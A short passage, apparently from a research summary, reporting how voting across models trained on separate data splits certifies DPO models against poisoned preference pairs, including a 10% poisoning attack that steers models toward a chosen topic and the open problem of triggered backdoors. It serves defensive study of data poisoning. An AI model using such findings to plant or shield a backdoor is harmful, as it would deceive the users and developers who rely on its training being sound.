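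Guarantees for DPO were much weaker. Ghitu and Wicker trained 20 models on separate parts of HH-RLHF. With OLMo-1B as the base model, the first token of the answer was guaranteed against one changed preference pair for 95% of prompts, but against nine for only 46%. The guaranteed part of the answer averaged 6.1 tokens with one changed pair and half a token with nine.

Voting can also help where the guarantee does not apply. In another test, an attack altered 10% of the preference data to make the model bring up a chosen subject, such as Tesla. That is enough to reach all 20 parts, so the guarantee does not hold. In the case where the attack worked best on a single model, voting still cut its success rate from 49% to 6%. The experiment doesn't show whether an attacker who planned for the vote would do better.

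Ghitu and Wicker describe triggered backdoors as an open problem. The voting rule applies to any prompt, including one with a trigger, but a wide lead on ordinary test prompts doesn't imply a wide lead once the trigger appears. The number of models also limits the guarantee. Souly and colleagues needed 250 planted documents for their backdoor, one more than 500 models can guarantee against. Splitting the documents among 500 models might well prevent any of them from learning the trigger, but few developers could afford to pretrain 500 language models to test this.
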